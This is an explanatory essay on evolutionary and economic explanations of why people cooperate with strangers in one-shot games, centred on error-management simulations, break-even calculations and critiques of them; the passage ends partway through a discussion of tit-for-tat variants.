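# Cooperation in one-shot encounters: misfiring disposition or sound policy?

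## The puzzle of kindness in anonymous one-shot games

In biology and economics, to cooperate is to accept a loss so that someone else benefits. People often do this for relatives, friends and colleagues. The standard explanations are that relatives share genes, while friends and colleagues can return the favour or warn others about anyone who doesn't. Helping a stranger is harder to explain in a one-shot interaction, where the two parties meet for a single round and never deal with each other again. It is harder still under anonymity, where neither the partner nor any third party can learn who made the choice. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, give the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a country she does not plan to visit again. The law does not require the tip, the waiter is not a relative, and nobody she knows is watching, yet many travellers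 leave one.

Researchers study such behaviour with small games played for real money. One of them, the prisoner's dilemma, contains most of the puzzle.

### One round and many rounds

Two players sit in separate rooms. Each can pay 1 to give the other 3, or do nothing, and neither sees the other's choice before making her own. Paying is cooperating; doing nothing is, in the jargon, defecting. Write b for the benefit and c for the cost, so that b = 3 and c = 1. One player's earnings are then:

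| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| **She defects** | b = 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns her 1 more whatever the partner does: 3 instead of 2 in the left column, and 0 instead of −1 in the right. The partner faces the same payoffs. If both therefore defect, each earns 0, although they could have earned 2 each by cooperating.

Now let the pair play again with probability w after every round. This w is the continuation probability, and the average number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), so w = 0.9 gives ten rounds. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, which means that she cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the other player's last move. Someone who cooperates with her throughout earns b − c a round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total on average. Someone who always defects takes b in the first round and nothing afterwards, because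 tit-for-tat answers defection with defection. Cooperating is worth more when

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w × b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is w = 1/3. At w = 0.9, the steady cooperator earns 20 and the defector earns 3. At w = 0.2, the cooperator earns 2.5 and the defector still earns 3, so defecting is better. A player could also alternate between defecting and cooperating, but the threshold for that strategy is the same.

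The idea behind this calculation comes from Robert Trivers (1971), who modelled in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* how natural selection can favour help between unrelated individuals and work against cheaters who take help without returning it. Biologists now call this direct reciprocity, which means helping someone because that person can return the help later. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The evolution of cooperation*, recast the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which two individuals meet again with some probability. They combined the mathematics with a computer tournament of strategies, which tit-for-tat won. Looking back on this work in *How to Promote Cooperation*, Axelrod wrote that reciprocity can be stable "provided the shadow of the future is long enough".

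In a one-shot interaction, w is zero, so the left side of the inequality is zero and cooperation is never advantageous, however large the benefit to the partner. The calculation also assumes a partner who reciprocates, a limit that critics of reciprocity explanations rely on heavily. Against someone who always defects, tit-for-tat loses 1 in the first round and never recovers it, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

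### What players do

Real players often cooperate in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Four other games each isolate a slightly different kind of generosity.

In the dictator game, the experimenter gives one player a sum of money and lets her pass any part of it, or none, to a stranger. The stranger can only accept her decision.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer proposes how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, so a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer.

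In the trust game, a first player decides how much to hand over to a second player, who gains more than the first gives up. The second player then decides how much to give back, and nothing compels her to give anything.

In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of her money to put into a common pool. Everyone shares the pool's yield, whether or not they paid in. A contribution raises the group's total earnings but returns less to the contributor than she put in, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

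In the dictator game, a player who wants only money keeps everything, but the usual gift is around 30 percent of the stake, according to Reason's *Why Are People "Irrationally" Generous to Strangers?*, a magazine report on the research. *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (Fehr and Henrich 2003) collects results from the other games. In trust experiments, between 40 and 60 percent of second players typically gave back more when they had received more. Often a similar share gave back nothing, regardless of what the first player did, so the puzzle concerns roughly half the players. In industrialised societies, responders in the ultimatum game are very likely to reject offers below 20 percent of the sum. High stakes change this little, even when the sum equals three months' income, as it did for players in one Indonesian study. In public goods games, contributions usually collapse over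 time unless players can pay to punish individuals who hold back, which a substantial fraction do.

In one experiment Fehr and Henrich describe, two people played a trust-like game. After the second player had moved, the first could pay to raise or lower the second player's earnings by 2.5 dollars for each dollar spent, and then the game ended. Many first players paid to reward high cooperation and to punish low cooperation, though they had little to gain because there was no later move to influence.

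Fehr and Henrich report that players never learned who their partners were, even after the session, and that in several experiments even the researchers could see only aggregate results. Much of the dispute is about whether players' feelings and habits fully adjust to such assurances of anonymity.

### Motives and evolutionary reasons

Someone who gives away 30 percent in a dictator game might explain that an even split seemed too much and keeping everything seemed mean, or that giving felt good. We need not doubt her, and an economist need not find her irrational. If she values the stranger's gain, giving may have got her exactly what she wanted, and Alexander (2005) points out in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Strong Reciprocity* that the self-interested agent of economic theory can have preferences of this kind.

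That explains why this person gave, but not why people have feelings that cost them money, or why natural selection or cultural learning did not eliminate those feelings. Biologists distinguish proximate explanations (the mechanism at work in the moment) from ultimate ones (the reason the mechanism exists). Krasnow and Delton call these surface logic and deep logic, and use sexual attraction as an example. The deep logic of attraction is finding fertile partners, but its surface logic relies on cues such as age and apparent health. Men are therefore attracted to women who use contraception, which did not exist when the cues evolved. Nobody concludes that the attraction is insincere or unrelated to reproduction.

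Trivers had already applied this reasoning to kindness, proposing that friendship, gratitude, sympathy and some aspects of guilt are adaptations that regulate the exchange of help. A person moved by sympathy is not calculating a return, even if sympathy spread because returns tended to follow. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) similarly conclude in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* that selection for profitable exchange may have built motives that produce generosity even when the giver expects no gain.

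A sincere motive is therefore poor evidence for choosing between evolutionary explanations. Showing that givers care about fairness, or enjoy giving, is evidence against the idea that they are scheming, but it does little to show whether reciprocity, competition between groups or social learning produced the feeling. The only explanation it helps to assess is that laboratory players misunderstand the game, since the choices of confused players need not express any kind motive.

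### The competing explanations

The mismatch hypothesis, which critics call the "big mistake" hypothesis, holds that humans have a disposition to cooperate, a standing tendency that operates without working out the payoffs of the case at hand. This disposition took shape in small ancestral groups, where encounters were rarely one-shot or anonymous, and it misfires in modern cities and laboratories, where it no longer brings the payoff that shaped it. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, liken this to the taste for sugar and fat, which was useful when both were scarce but is harmful in a supermarket. Burnham and Johnson (2005), in *The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation*, defend the hypothesis. They argue that the behaviour is long known, maladaptive and the result of ordinary selection on individuals, and they disagree with colleagues who present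 it as a newly discovered adaptation produced by group selection. Hagen and Hammerstein, who also support the mismatch hypothesis, criticise the group-selection reading of the experiments in *Game theory and human evolution*. They suggest that the results instead expose limits in the models of the mind that economists and biologists take for granted.

Error management replaces the premise that ancestral life was free of one-shot encounters with a weaker one, that nobody could be sure which encounters were one-shot. Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that such certainty was impossible, because two people may meet again as long as both are alive. An encounter becomes one-shot only in retrospect, for instance when one of them dies. Treating a one-shot encounter as repeated wastes a single favour, while treating a repeated one as one-shot can forfeit years of beneficial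 exchange. Selection should therefore favour the first error, and in the group's computer simulations it did. Raihani and Bshary draw a comparison with a meerkat that flees at every alarm call. It often runs when there is no predator, but it is better off than a meerkat that waits to be sure. Some critics count error management as a variety of mismatch, but the two make different claims about the past. Evidence that ancestral people often met passing strangers would weaken error management much less than mismatch.

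Ernst Fehr, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Robert Boyd take the laboratory behaviour closer to face value, as what they call strong reciprocity. This is a willingness to reward cooperation and punish its absence even when doing so leaves oneself worse off and can bring no future gain. Fehr and Henrich show how it differs from Trivers's kind of reciprocity with a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. If the first has cooperated, the second earns 5 by cooperating too and 7 by defecting. In a single anonymous round, a person whose kindness depends on future returns defects, while a strong reciprocator cooperates. Since this behaviour leaves the individual worse off, its defenders look for a benefit to the group. They argue that groups with many strong reciprocators hold together better in wars and famines and outlast groups with few. A familiar difficulty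 is that people move between groups and take their genes with them, which reduces the genetic differences that selection between groups needs. Most defenders therefore rely on cultural differences, which can persist because newcomers can adopt local customs. Raihani and Bshary raise another difficulty. Competition between groups should favour kindness towards one's own group, and it is unclear why players would treat an anonymous partner as a member of theirs.

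The norm psychology hypothesis, which Joseph Henrich and Peter Richerson developed with others, shares proponents and arguments with strong reciprocity. But it holds that people evolved a readiness to learn and follow the rules of their own society, whatever they are, rather than a fixed taste for cooperation. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, contrasts it with mismatch, which assumes that repeated dealings made ancestral groups uniformly cooperative. Norm psychology assumes that the groups settled into many different patterns, some cooperative and some not, so a newborn did best to learn whichever one surrounded it. On this view, a player who gives in the laboratory is applying a rule she learned at home. Alexander leans the same way, arguing that recognising a benefit, a gift or a broken rule depends more on general-purpose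 beliefs about other people than on any special mechanism for reciprocity. Qirko (2021), in *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, proposes another role for culture, where people learn so much about those they have never met from titles, roles and their outward markers that large societies contain few perfect strangers. That seems true of a waiter, but much less so of an unseen partner in a laboratory.

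The last explanation is that players are confused about the game. Gintis (2005) recalls that an earlier generation of experimenters generally attributed unselfish choices to faulty reasoning, and Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West have revived this explanation for public goods games. One argument for it is that when the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, misunderstandings can only raise contributions, and the experimenter may record them as generosity. On this view, contributions usually fall over repeated rounds because players learn where their money goes. But the fall could be explained equally well by willing contributors getting tired of supporting those who hold back. Confusion is also a less plausible explanation of giving in the dictator game, whose rules take one sentence to state.

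### What "mistake" can mean

People on different sides of this debate often use the words "mistake", "misfire" and "maladaptation", but they apply them to different things. A worked example helps separate the meanings. It uses the payoffs from above and assumes, for simplicity, that every stranger plays tit-for-tat.

Suppose someone cannot tell which strangers she will meet again. One meeting in five turns into a repeated interaction with w = 0.9, and the other four are one-shot. Cooperating in a one-shot meeting earns her 2 where defecting would have earned 3, a loss of 1. Cooperating in a repeated one earns her 20 on average where constant defection would have earned 3, a gain of 17. Over five meetings, cooperating with strangers therefore leaves her 17 − 4 = 13 better off than defecting.

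An act can be a loss even when it follows the best policy given what the actor can know. She lost something by cooperating in four meetings out of five, and with perfect foresight she would have defected in those four. But cooperating was the better of the two policies open to her, and dropping it would have lost her far more than it saved.

If she moves to a city where only one stranger in a hundred turns up again and carries on as before, then over a hundred meetings she gains 17 once and loses 1 ninety-nine times, which leaves her 82 worse off than a constant defector. The same policy benefited her where she acquired it. Whether a particular act was a loss, whether the policy behind it was beneficial on average where it evolved, and whether the policy is beneficial now are separate questions.

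On the single act there is surprisingly little disagreement. Raihani and Bshary tabulate six theories by whether helping is adaptive in an anonymous one-shot laboratory game. Five get a plain "no", and competition between groups gets a "maybe". The real disputes are about policies:

| Explanation | Did the policy pay where it evolved? | Does it pay now? |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | Yes, because one-shot encounters were rare | No, where they have become common |
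| Error management | Yes, even with one-shot encounters in the mix | Depends on how often strangers meet again |
| Strong reciprocity | Yes for the group; the individual gained through the group's survival, if at all | Depends on whether groups still compete in this way |
| Norm psychology | Yes, but the policy is "learn the local rules" | Depends on the rules, and on the penalty for breaking them |
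| Confusion | There was no policy of giving to strangers | Players try to earn money and err |

Fehr and Henrich's attack on the "maladaptation" account targets the last column. They observe that if one-shot encounters are now frequent and strong reciprocators lose by them, selection should be reducing the number of strong reciprocators, and the trait survives only because selection has not had time to remove it. Error management implies this only if repeat meetings have become too rare or too poorly rewarded to make up for the wasted favours. The same gift to a stranger can therefore be maladaptive, as Burnham and Johnson call it, and the output of well-engineered decision-making, as Delton and colleagues call it.

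## Models in which cooperating with strangers is the best policy

The error-management argument assumes that a wasted favour does much less harm than a lost partner. Delton and Krasnow (2014) recall that theorists of social norms found this argument unconvincing while it was purely verbal. Their complaint was fair, because kindness to strangers is good policy only if the loss of a partner is large enough, and likely enough, to outweigh the wasted favours. The simulations that Delton and colleagues published in 2011 quantified both the size and the likelihood of that loss.

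### The simulated world

Each run has 500 agents. An agent is a short rule for choosing what to do, plus one or two inherited numbers that the rule uses. The program sorts the agents at random into 250 pairs and makes each pair either one-shot or repeated. One-shot pairs play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Repeated pairs also start with one round, but after each round they play another with probability w. After this one pairing, agents reproduce, on average in proportion to their earnings plus a fixed baseline, and die. The offspring inherit their parent's numbers, with a 5 percent chance of a small random change. The cycle runs for 10,000 generations.

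Because pairing is random, cooperators meet each other no more often than by chance. The population also contains no groups that could compete, and no third party learns how anyone behaved. So if cooperation spreads, it is because the individuals who cooperated earned more.

In Delton and colleagues' model, an agent can either play tit-for-tat or defect in every round. They therefore take reciprocity for granted and ask how a reciprocator should treat a stranger. Krasnow and Delton defend this starting point by noting that even proponents of group selection accept that humans have an evolved psychology for exchange.

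An agent doesn't know whether its pair is one-shot or repeated. It sees only a number attached to its partner, the cue, which stands for everything that might hint at a future meeting, such as a familiar accent or the distance from home. The program draws the cue from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred below zero for one-shot pairs, and from one of the same width centred above zero for repeated pairs. Because the curves overlap, a low cue makes a one-shot pair likely but never certain. In the middle setting the centres lie at −1 and +1, two standard deviations apart. If half of all pairs are repeated, a partner with a cue of −0.5 still has a 27 percent chance of belonging to a repeated pair. Agents get this evidence without giving anything up, whereas in a later model by Adam Bear and David Rand they can give up part of their payoff to find out more.

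As long as the curves overlap, no rule can avoid both errors. A stricter rule wastes fewer favours on partners who will leave but rejects more who would have stayed.

Delton and colleagues varied the benefit from 1.5 to 10 times the cost, the average length of a repeated pair from 2 to 100 rounds, and the share of one-shot pairs from 10 to 90 percent. They call these shares a worst case for their hypothesis, because they think even 10 percent is probably ten times too high for ancestral hunter-gatherers. That estimate is a guess, and anyone who thinks ancestral people often met passing strangers will reject it. The results they emphasise do not depend on the estimate, because they come from runs in which half the pairs were one-shot.

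### Accurate beliefs and an evolving willingness

The textbook advice for such a world is to form the most accurate belief possible about the encounter, then do whatever brings the greatest benefit if that belief is true. Delton and colleagues tested each part of this advice by holding the other fixed, in two sets of 3,000 runs.

In the first set of runs, called the willingness runs here, each agent uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to combine the cue with the true share of one-shot pairs. Its estimate is therefore as good as the evidence allows. If the pair is more likely one-shot than repeated, the agent "believes" that it is one-shot and cooperates with an inherited probability that starts near 0. A matching probability for pairs that the agent believes to be repeated starts near 1. Both starting values follow the textbook advice, and if that advice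 is right, selection should not change them.

Suppose the benefit is three times the cost, half the pairs are one-shot, and the two bell curves stand two standard deviations apart. An agent that concludes its pair is one-shot is wrong 16 percent of the time. Agents holding that belief still evolved to cooperate 87 percent of the time when repeated pairs lasted 5 rounds on average, and 96 percent when they lasted 10. When the curves stood three standard deviations apart, a one-shot belief was wrong only 7 percent of the time, and agents holding it evolved to cooperate 47 percent of the time when repeated pairs averaged 10 rounds.

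Taken alone, the 47 percent result could reflect either weak selection for cooperation or no selection at all. Without selection, mutation and luck in reproduction would let the inherited number wander between 0 and 1, and after enough generations its average across many runs would settle near one half. The results of 87 and 96 percent are much harder to explain by drift.

### Beliefs that evolve

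In the other set, the threshold runs, agents always act on their belief, defecting if they believe the pair is one-shot and cooperating otherwise. Evolution changes how they form that belief. An agent compares its partner's cue with an inherited threshold and treats the pair as repeated if the cue is higher. The threshold starts at the value that makes the two errors equally common. When the curves are two standard deviations apart, agents at that threshold cooperate in 16 percent of one-shot pairs and defect in 16 percent of repeated ones.

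Selection lowered the threshold. When the benefit of cooperation was again three times its cost, agents eventually cooperated in about 60 percent of the pairs that really were one-shot and defected in only 1 percent of the repeated ones. Their beliefs became less accurate overall, but they earned more.

Delton and colleagues do not choose which version is closer to human beings, and they suspect that selection worked on both beliefs and motives. Economists tend to prefer the willingness runs, because in those runs beliefs are rational and only preferences vary. Participants in laboratory games also usually report believing the experimenter's assurance that the game would be played once. Delton and colleagues reply that a verbal report and the threshold that governs conduct may come from different systems in the mind, so someone can sincerely say that she will never meet her partner again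 while her behaviour follows a different estimate. This is plausible as psychology, but it means that the hypothesis can be tested only through behaviour, not questionnaires.

The two sets also differ in which parameters mattered most. In the willingness runs, the continuation probability accounted for about 33 percent of the variation in cooperation between runs, and the share of one-shot pairs for only 2 percent. In the threshold runs, the share of one-shot pairs accounted for 32 percent and the continuation probability for 17 percent. This is probably because the Bayesian agents had already allowed for the share of one-shot pairs in forming their beliefs, while in the threshold runs the threshold had to adjust to it. How easily agents could tell the two kinds of pair apart accounted for about 1 percent or less in both sets. But even in the easiest setting the two curves overlapped by 13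 percent, so Delton and colleagues never simulated a world in which agents could reliably recognize one-shot encounters.

### The break-even probability

The simulations report what happened at particular settings. To find out when cooperating with a likely stranger pays in general, Delton and colleagues also wrote down the earnings of an agent that believes its pair is one-shot, and worked out its best reply to a given partner. Their equation spells out how both players arrive at their beliefs and is rather long, but dividing it by the probability of holding a one-shot belief makes it much shorter. Let p be the chance that the pair is in fact repeated, and k the chance that the partner cooperates if it is. Cooperating then earns more than defecting when

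p × k × (b − c) × w/(1 − w) > c.

The right side is what the agent gives up by doing the first favour, whether or not the pair is repeated. On the left, w/(1 − w) is the average number of rounds that follow the first in a repeated pair, and each of those rounds is worth b − c to the agent if both players cooperate. The agent gets this benefit only if the pair is repeated and the partner is a cooperator, which is why the left side includes the factors p and k.

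If partners always cooperate in repeated pairs, k is 1 and drops out. Solving for p gives the break-even probability, the chance of meeting again above which cooperating with a stranger pays on average:

p* = c(1 − w) / (w(b − c)).

The following values take c as 1.

| Average rounds in a repeated pair | w | p* when b = 1.5 | p* when b = 3 | p* when b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | never pays | 0.5 | 0.111 |
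| 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.222 | 0.056 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The 0.056 for ten rounds is about one in eighteen, which is between the one in five and one in a hundred of the earlier worked example. If relationships last 100 rounds, though, even one in a hundred is enough.

In the cell marked "never pays", the formula gives a number above 1. This happens exactly when w × b is smaller than c, so reciprocity fails even between partners who are certain to interact repeatedly. This explains why Delton and colleagues found that the settings where one-shot cooperation failed to evolve were largely those where cooperation of any kind left the cooperator worse off.

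Equivalently, cooperation is the better policy if the agent can expect more than c/(b − c) further rounds with this stranger. The expected number of further rounds is p multiplied by w/(1 − w). With b = 3 and c = 1, it has to be more than half a round.

### Setting the formula against the simulations

In the case that ended at 96 percent cooperation, a belief that an encounter was one-shot was wrong 16 percent of the time. The break-even value was 5.6 percent, so cooperating was clearly the better policy. In the other two cases it was only slightly better. The chance of error was 16 percent against a break-even value of 12.5 percent where cooperation reached 87 percent, and 7 percent against 5.6 percent where it reached 47 percent. Strictly, the equation implies that agents should cooperate either always or never. But near the break-even point the difference in earnings is small, and with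 500 agents chance can easily outweigh it, which probably explains the intermediate figures.

The partner's behaviour, k, also matters, most of all at the start of a run. With five rounds and a 16 percent chance of error, 84 percent of partners in repeated pairs initially recognise the pair as repeated and cooperate. This raises the break-even value from 12.5 to about 14.9 percent, still just below the actual chance of 15.9 percent. As willingness to cooperate spreads, more partners cooperate and the break-even value falls, which favours further cooperation.

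Where one-shot pairs are very common, the same factor works against cooperation. Suppose 90 percent of pairs are one-shot, with ten rounds and the curves two standard deviations apart as before. An agent that believes its pair is one-shot is wrong only about 6 percent of the time. Because agents expect most pairs to be one-shot, more than half of those in repeated pairs mistake them for one-shot and at first defect. The break-even value starts at 12 percent, twice the actual chance of being wrong, so selection keeps cooperation low.

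Cooperation is also near-universal in the willingness runs partly because the agents crudely turn their probability estimate into a yes or a no, and then treat every "one-shot" case alike. With the curves two standard deviations apart, a partner with a cue of −3 has about one chance in 400 of belonging to a repeated pair, well below the one in eighteen needed for ten rounds. An agent that cooperates 96 percent of the time when it believes an encounter is one-shot is as likely to cooperate with this partner as with one whose cue is −0.1 and whose chance is 45 percent.

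Agents in the threshold runs can tell these partners apart. Their best threshold is the point where the chance that a pair is repeated has fallen to p*. With that threshold, they should cooperate in 49 percent of one-shot pairs if repeated pairs last five rounds, and in 66 percent if they last ten. The simulated 60 percent falls in that range. The best policy is therefore generous, but agents following it still defect when the evidence that a pair is one-shot is strong enough. An experimenter who explains that the game is played once and anonymously is trying to supply such evidence. Error management can therefore account for generosity in the laboratory only if valuable relationships were so long that a one in 200 chance of one was worth a favour, or if the mind does not give the experimenter's promise full weight.

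### Whether a second meeting was likely

The formula gives the minimum chance of another meeting required, but doesn't estimate what the chance actually was. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2013), in *Meeting now suggests we will meet again*, argue that a first meeting is evidence that there will be a second. People on foot stay in roughly the same area from one day to the next. If two of them meet, they probably live or forage near each other, so they are more likely to meet again.

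Krasnow and colleagues tested this with 8,250 simulations that contain no cooperation. Populations of 125, 250 or 500 agents wander around a square for 500 steps, each in a random direction and usually short. The program records a meeting each time two agents come within a set distance of each other. To make the proportions realistic, the researchers used surveys of traditionally living peoples, which give an average of one person per four square kilometres. On that scale, the typical step ranged from under 200 metres to almost 2 kilometres across the runs, and the meeting distance ranged from about 100 metres to 1.1 kilometres.

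Agents who met had about a 50 percent chance of meeting again at the middle setting for step length, and about a 60 percent chance at the middle setting for meeting distance. Krasnow and colleagues estimated how much of this came from staying in the neighbourhood by subtracting the chance that any two agents would meet in future, whether or not they were meeting now. The difference was over 30 percentage points in the first case and over 40 in the second. It disappeared in 750 further runs in which agents jumped to a random place at every step. Population size had almost no effect, and it didn't matter whether the square had hard edges or wrapped around.

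If the benefit is three times the cost, cooperating breaks even when it leads to an average of half a further round. A 50 to 60 percent chance of even one more meeting would therefore be just enough, if the partner reciprocates. Krasnow and colleagues point out that real foragers visit the same water, food and shelter, which should bring them together more often than random walking does.

Other features of the simulation also make the result look stronger than it is. Two people half a kilometre apart in woodland may pass without noticing each other, and a meeting in which neither has anything to offer is no opportunity for exchange. The more serious limitation is that every agent lives in the same square for its whole life, so the "strangers" are neighbours who have not met yet. Critics who say that ancestral people dealt with outsiders mean trading partners and enemies whose home ranges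 lay elsewhere. The simulation does not address such encounters, because nobody arrives from outside or leaves. Raihani and Bshary therefore go too far when they write that, given these findings, a first meeting "by definition" implies a repeated interaction.

If the argument holds for neighbours, selection could build in a default expectation of meeting again that requires no conscious thought. Krasnow and colleagues compare this to colour vision. The visual system corrects for the light sources that people have always lived under, but the correction fails in the artificial light of a car park at night, and a yellow car looks blue even to someone who knows it is yellow. Similarly, someone may understand that a game is played once and still feel inclined to act as if she will meet the other player again, because that expectation is built into her social instincts. Krasnow and colleagues also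 expect the default to adjust to experience, so that people who live where everyone travels less should be more cooperative.

Other animals also live in one place and meet their neighbours repeatedly, yet few are generous to strangers. Krasnow and colleagues attribute the difference to the gains from exchange. In the 2011 simulations, one-shot cooperation evolved under reasonable settings only when the average benefit was more than two or three times the cost. Humans with specialised skills and knowledge could often reach that ratio, but it is hard to see how other species could in most of their interactions.

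### Recognition and anonymity

All of these calculations assume that partners recognise each other when they meet again. In a footnote, Delton and colleagues explain that anonymity in an experiment both keeps third parties from reacting to what a player did and keeps the two partners from recognising each other later. Their simulations include only the first kind of anonymity.

So p should be the chance of meeting again and being recognised. If a partner would recognise the agent only half the time, the chance of another meeting has to be about twice as high for cooperation to be the best policy. If nobody can recognise anybody, no chance of meeting again is high enough. Two participants in an anonymous game may well live on the same corridor and run into each other the next morning, but neither will know that the other was their partner, so neither can return a favour or a slight.

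The simulations therefore support a claim about which policy selection would have favoured among people who met face to face and could usually recognise one another. They do not show that a generous player gains anything in the laboratory. The model applies directly to tipping a waiter abroad, because he sees whether the customer leaves a tip and would recognise her if she came back. It does not cover an unseen partner in a laboratory, although the two cases are often discussed together. Explaining cooperation there requires the further claim that a disposition formed in dealings with visible people also operates when the partner is hidden.

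Delton and colleagues suggest an argument for that step. People are also uncertain about whether anyone is watching, and wrongly assuming privacy can be much more harmful than wrongly assuming an audience, so selection should have made people slow to believe in anonymity as well. This argument has the same form as the previous one, but they did not simulate it, and the numerical results for one kind of uncertainty do not apply to the other.

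### Favours that pay without a second meeting

Recipients of anonymous gifts in the laboratory cannot reciprocate, so some theorists doubt that the standard games resemble the situations that shaped human generosity. Raihani and Bshary describe two kinds of model in which cooperating with a stranger can benefit the cooperator within a single encounter.

One kind of model changes the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two drivers coming from opposite directions find a snowdrift across the road. Each would like the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than spend the night there. The best reply to a partner who does nothing is therefore to cooperate, not to defect as in the prisoner's dilemma. With more players, the equivalent is a task that needs only one volunteer. In such games, volunteers do well when they are rare and badly when they are common, so selection preserves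 both types instead of leading everyone to defect. An individual who cannot tell what the others will do does best to cooperate some of the time.

In the other model, the players can divide their contributions. Raihani and Bshary think it more likely that strangers who traded in the past each handed over a little, watched what the other did, and stopped if nothing came back, than that they exchanged closed boxes and looked inside after parting. The encounter is one-shot, but it contains many decisions, and the threat of stopping sustains cooperation as the prospect of a future meeting does in tit-for-tat.

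Both ideas help explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, where a player might apply habits from superficially similar situations. They help less with the dictator game, where the partner has nothing to contribute and there is no second instalment to withhold. Raihani and Bshary also accept that nobody knows how many of the dilemmas in human history had such payoffs.

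### Partners who forgive

The calculation behind the 2011 results assumes that a player who defects in the first round never reforms and that a tit-for-tat partner never cooperates with her again, so a single wrong decision at the start ends their cooperation for good. McNally and Tanner objected to this in a letter published the same year. They argued, according to Raihani and Bshary, that a player who starts by defecting could begin to cooperate once she sees that the interaction is continuing, and that a forgiving partner would accept the change. She could then avoid doing a favour in every one-shot encounter and lose little in the repeated ones.

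For example, when b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, a hesitant player might defect in the first round and cooperate in every later round, with a partner who plays tit-for-tat. She earns 3 instead of 2 in round one, but her partner defects in response in round two, so she earns −1 instead of 2. Both cooperate from round three. If the interaction is repeated, she earns 1.7 less on average than if she had cooperated from the start, while a player who always defects earns 17 less.

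Cooperating in the first round now gives up c for certain and avoids one round of punishment, worth b, if the game continues. It beats hesitating only when p exceeds c/(w × b), which is 0.37 here. Longer relationships barely lower this threshold, because hesitating leads to only one round of punishment however many rounds follow. With these payoffs, the threshold never falls below one third. If the partner overlooks the first defection entirely, hesitating is better at any p.

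Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, concede that hesitant strategies would weaken selection for first-round cooperation, but maintain that its direction would stay the same. The calculation above does not support this for their own examples, because an agent with a 16 or 7 percent chance of being in a repeated pair is far below 37 percent and should hesitate. Zefferman added more flexible strategies to the simulation and likewise found that the advantage of cooperating shrank greatly and in some cases reversed. The claim about direction does hold if the chance of another meeting was as high as the wandering agents' 50 to 60 percent and partners punished at least once. The dispute therefore depends on how often strangers met again, which the 2011 model had seemed to make almost irrelevant.

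Another argument in the reply is that a hesitant strategy is a poor model of people, since people are often generous on the first move and a hesitant player never is. That is true, but first-move generosity is what needs explaining. If hesitating would have earned more, then people's not hesitating counts against the proposed explanation.

Delton and colleagues checked their original results by letting agents defect by accident in 5 percent of the rounds in which they meant to cooperate. They also replaced tit-for-tat with GRIM, a strategy that defects forever after its partner defects once. When both players make such errors, cooperation breaks down after about ten rounds, however long the pair stays together. One-shot cooperation still evolved, and fell substantially only when 90 percent of pairs were one-shot. This is good evidence that the result survives accidents and shorter relationships,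 but it does not settle McNally and Tanner's worry about partners who forgive more, because GRIM is even less forgiving than tit-for-tat.

Their better defence may be partner choice, which neither side had modelled. Agents in these simulations cannot leave, but Raihani and Bshary observe that in ordinary life people choose their partners and abandon the unrewarding ones. A snubbed stranger can deal with someone else instead of staying to punish or forgive. A first defection then forfeits the relationship after all, and the break-even probability moves back towards its original low value, depending on how quickly the defector can find another partner. Raihani and Bshary cite models by John McNamara and colleagues in which a cooperative first move tests the other person. As long as some people are more cooperative than others, the chance of finding a good partner is worth the occasional loss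 to a cheat.

The first favour in such a test can be small. Raihani and Bshary note that strangers hold doors and carry bags for each other but do not hand out hundred-dollar bills, and that stakes can grow as a relationship develops. If the helper gives up a tenth as much on the first favour as on later ones, and withholding that favour would drive the partner away, the break-even probability for ten rounds falls from about 5.6 percent to about 0.6 percent. Small kindnesses to strangers are then very easy to justify as a policy, but this argument does less to justify giving a stranger 30 percent of the stake in a dictator game.

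## Models in which repeated interaction does not produce one-shot cooperation

The argument that kindness to strangers is a good policy depends on partners who cooperate in long relationships and hold a bad start against someone. Delton and colleagues assumed such partners in their simulations, but their critics ask whether evolution would have produced them. If long relationships do not reliably make people cooperative, or do so only after a cautious first round, people would have little disposition to cooperate that could carry over to strangers.

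### Many ways for a long relationship to go

Game theorists have known since the 1950s that repetition permits many patterns of behaviour besides cooperation. According to the folk theorem, almost any pattern can be an equilibrium if the game is likely enough to continue and the pattern leaves each player better off than if everyone always defected. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own behaviour. The players follow the pattern and stop cooperating with anyone who breaks it.

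In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, two players who always cooperate earn 20 each on average. If they instead take turns cooperating, the player who goes first earns about 9 and the other about 11, and either would lose by stopping if that ended the arrangement. If both defect in the first round and cooperate from the second, they earn 18 each. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, and it earns them nothing. Zefferman cites a remark by the anthropologist Robert Boyd that when so many things are equilibria, we learn little by showing that reciprocity is one of them.

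Tit-for-tat also has its own weakness, which Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum described in 1987 using two variants of the strategy. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round, then copies its partner's last move as the original does.

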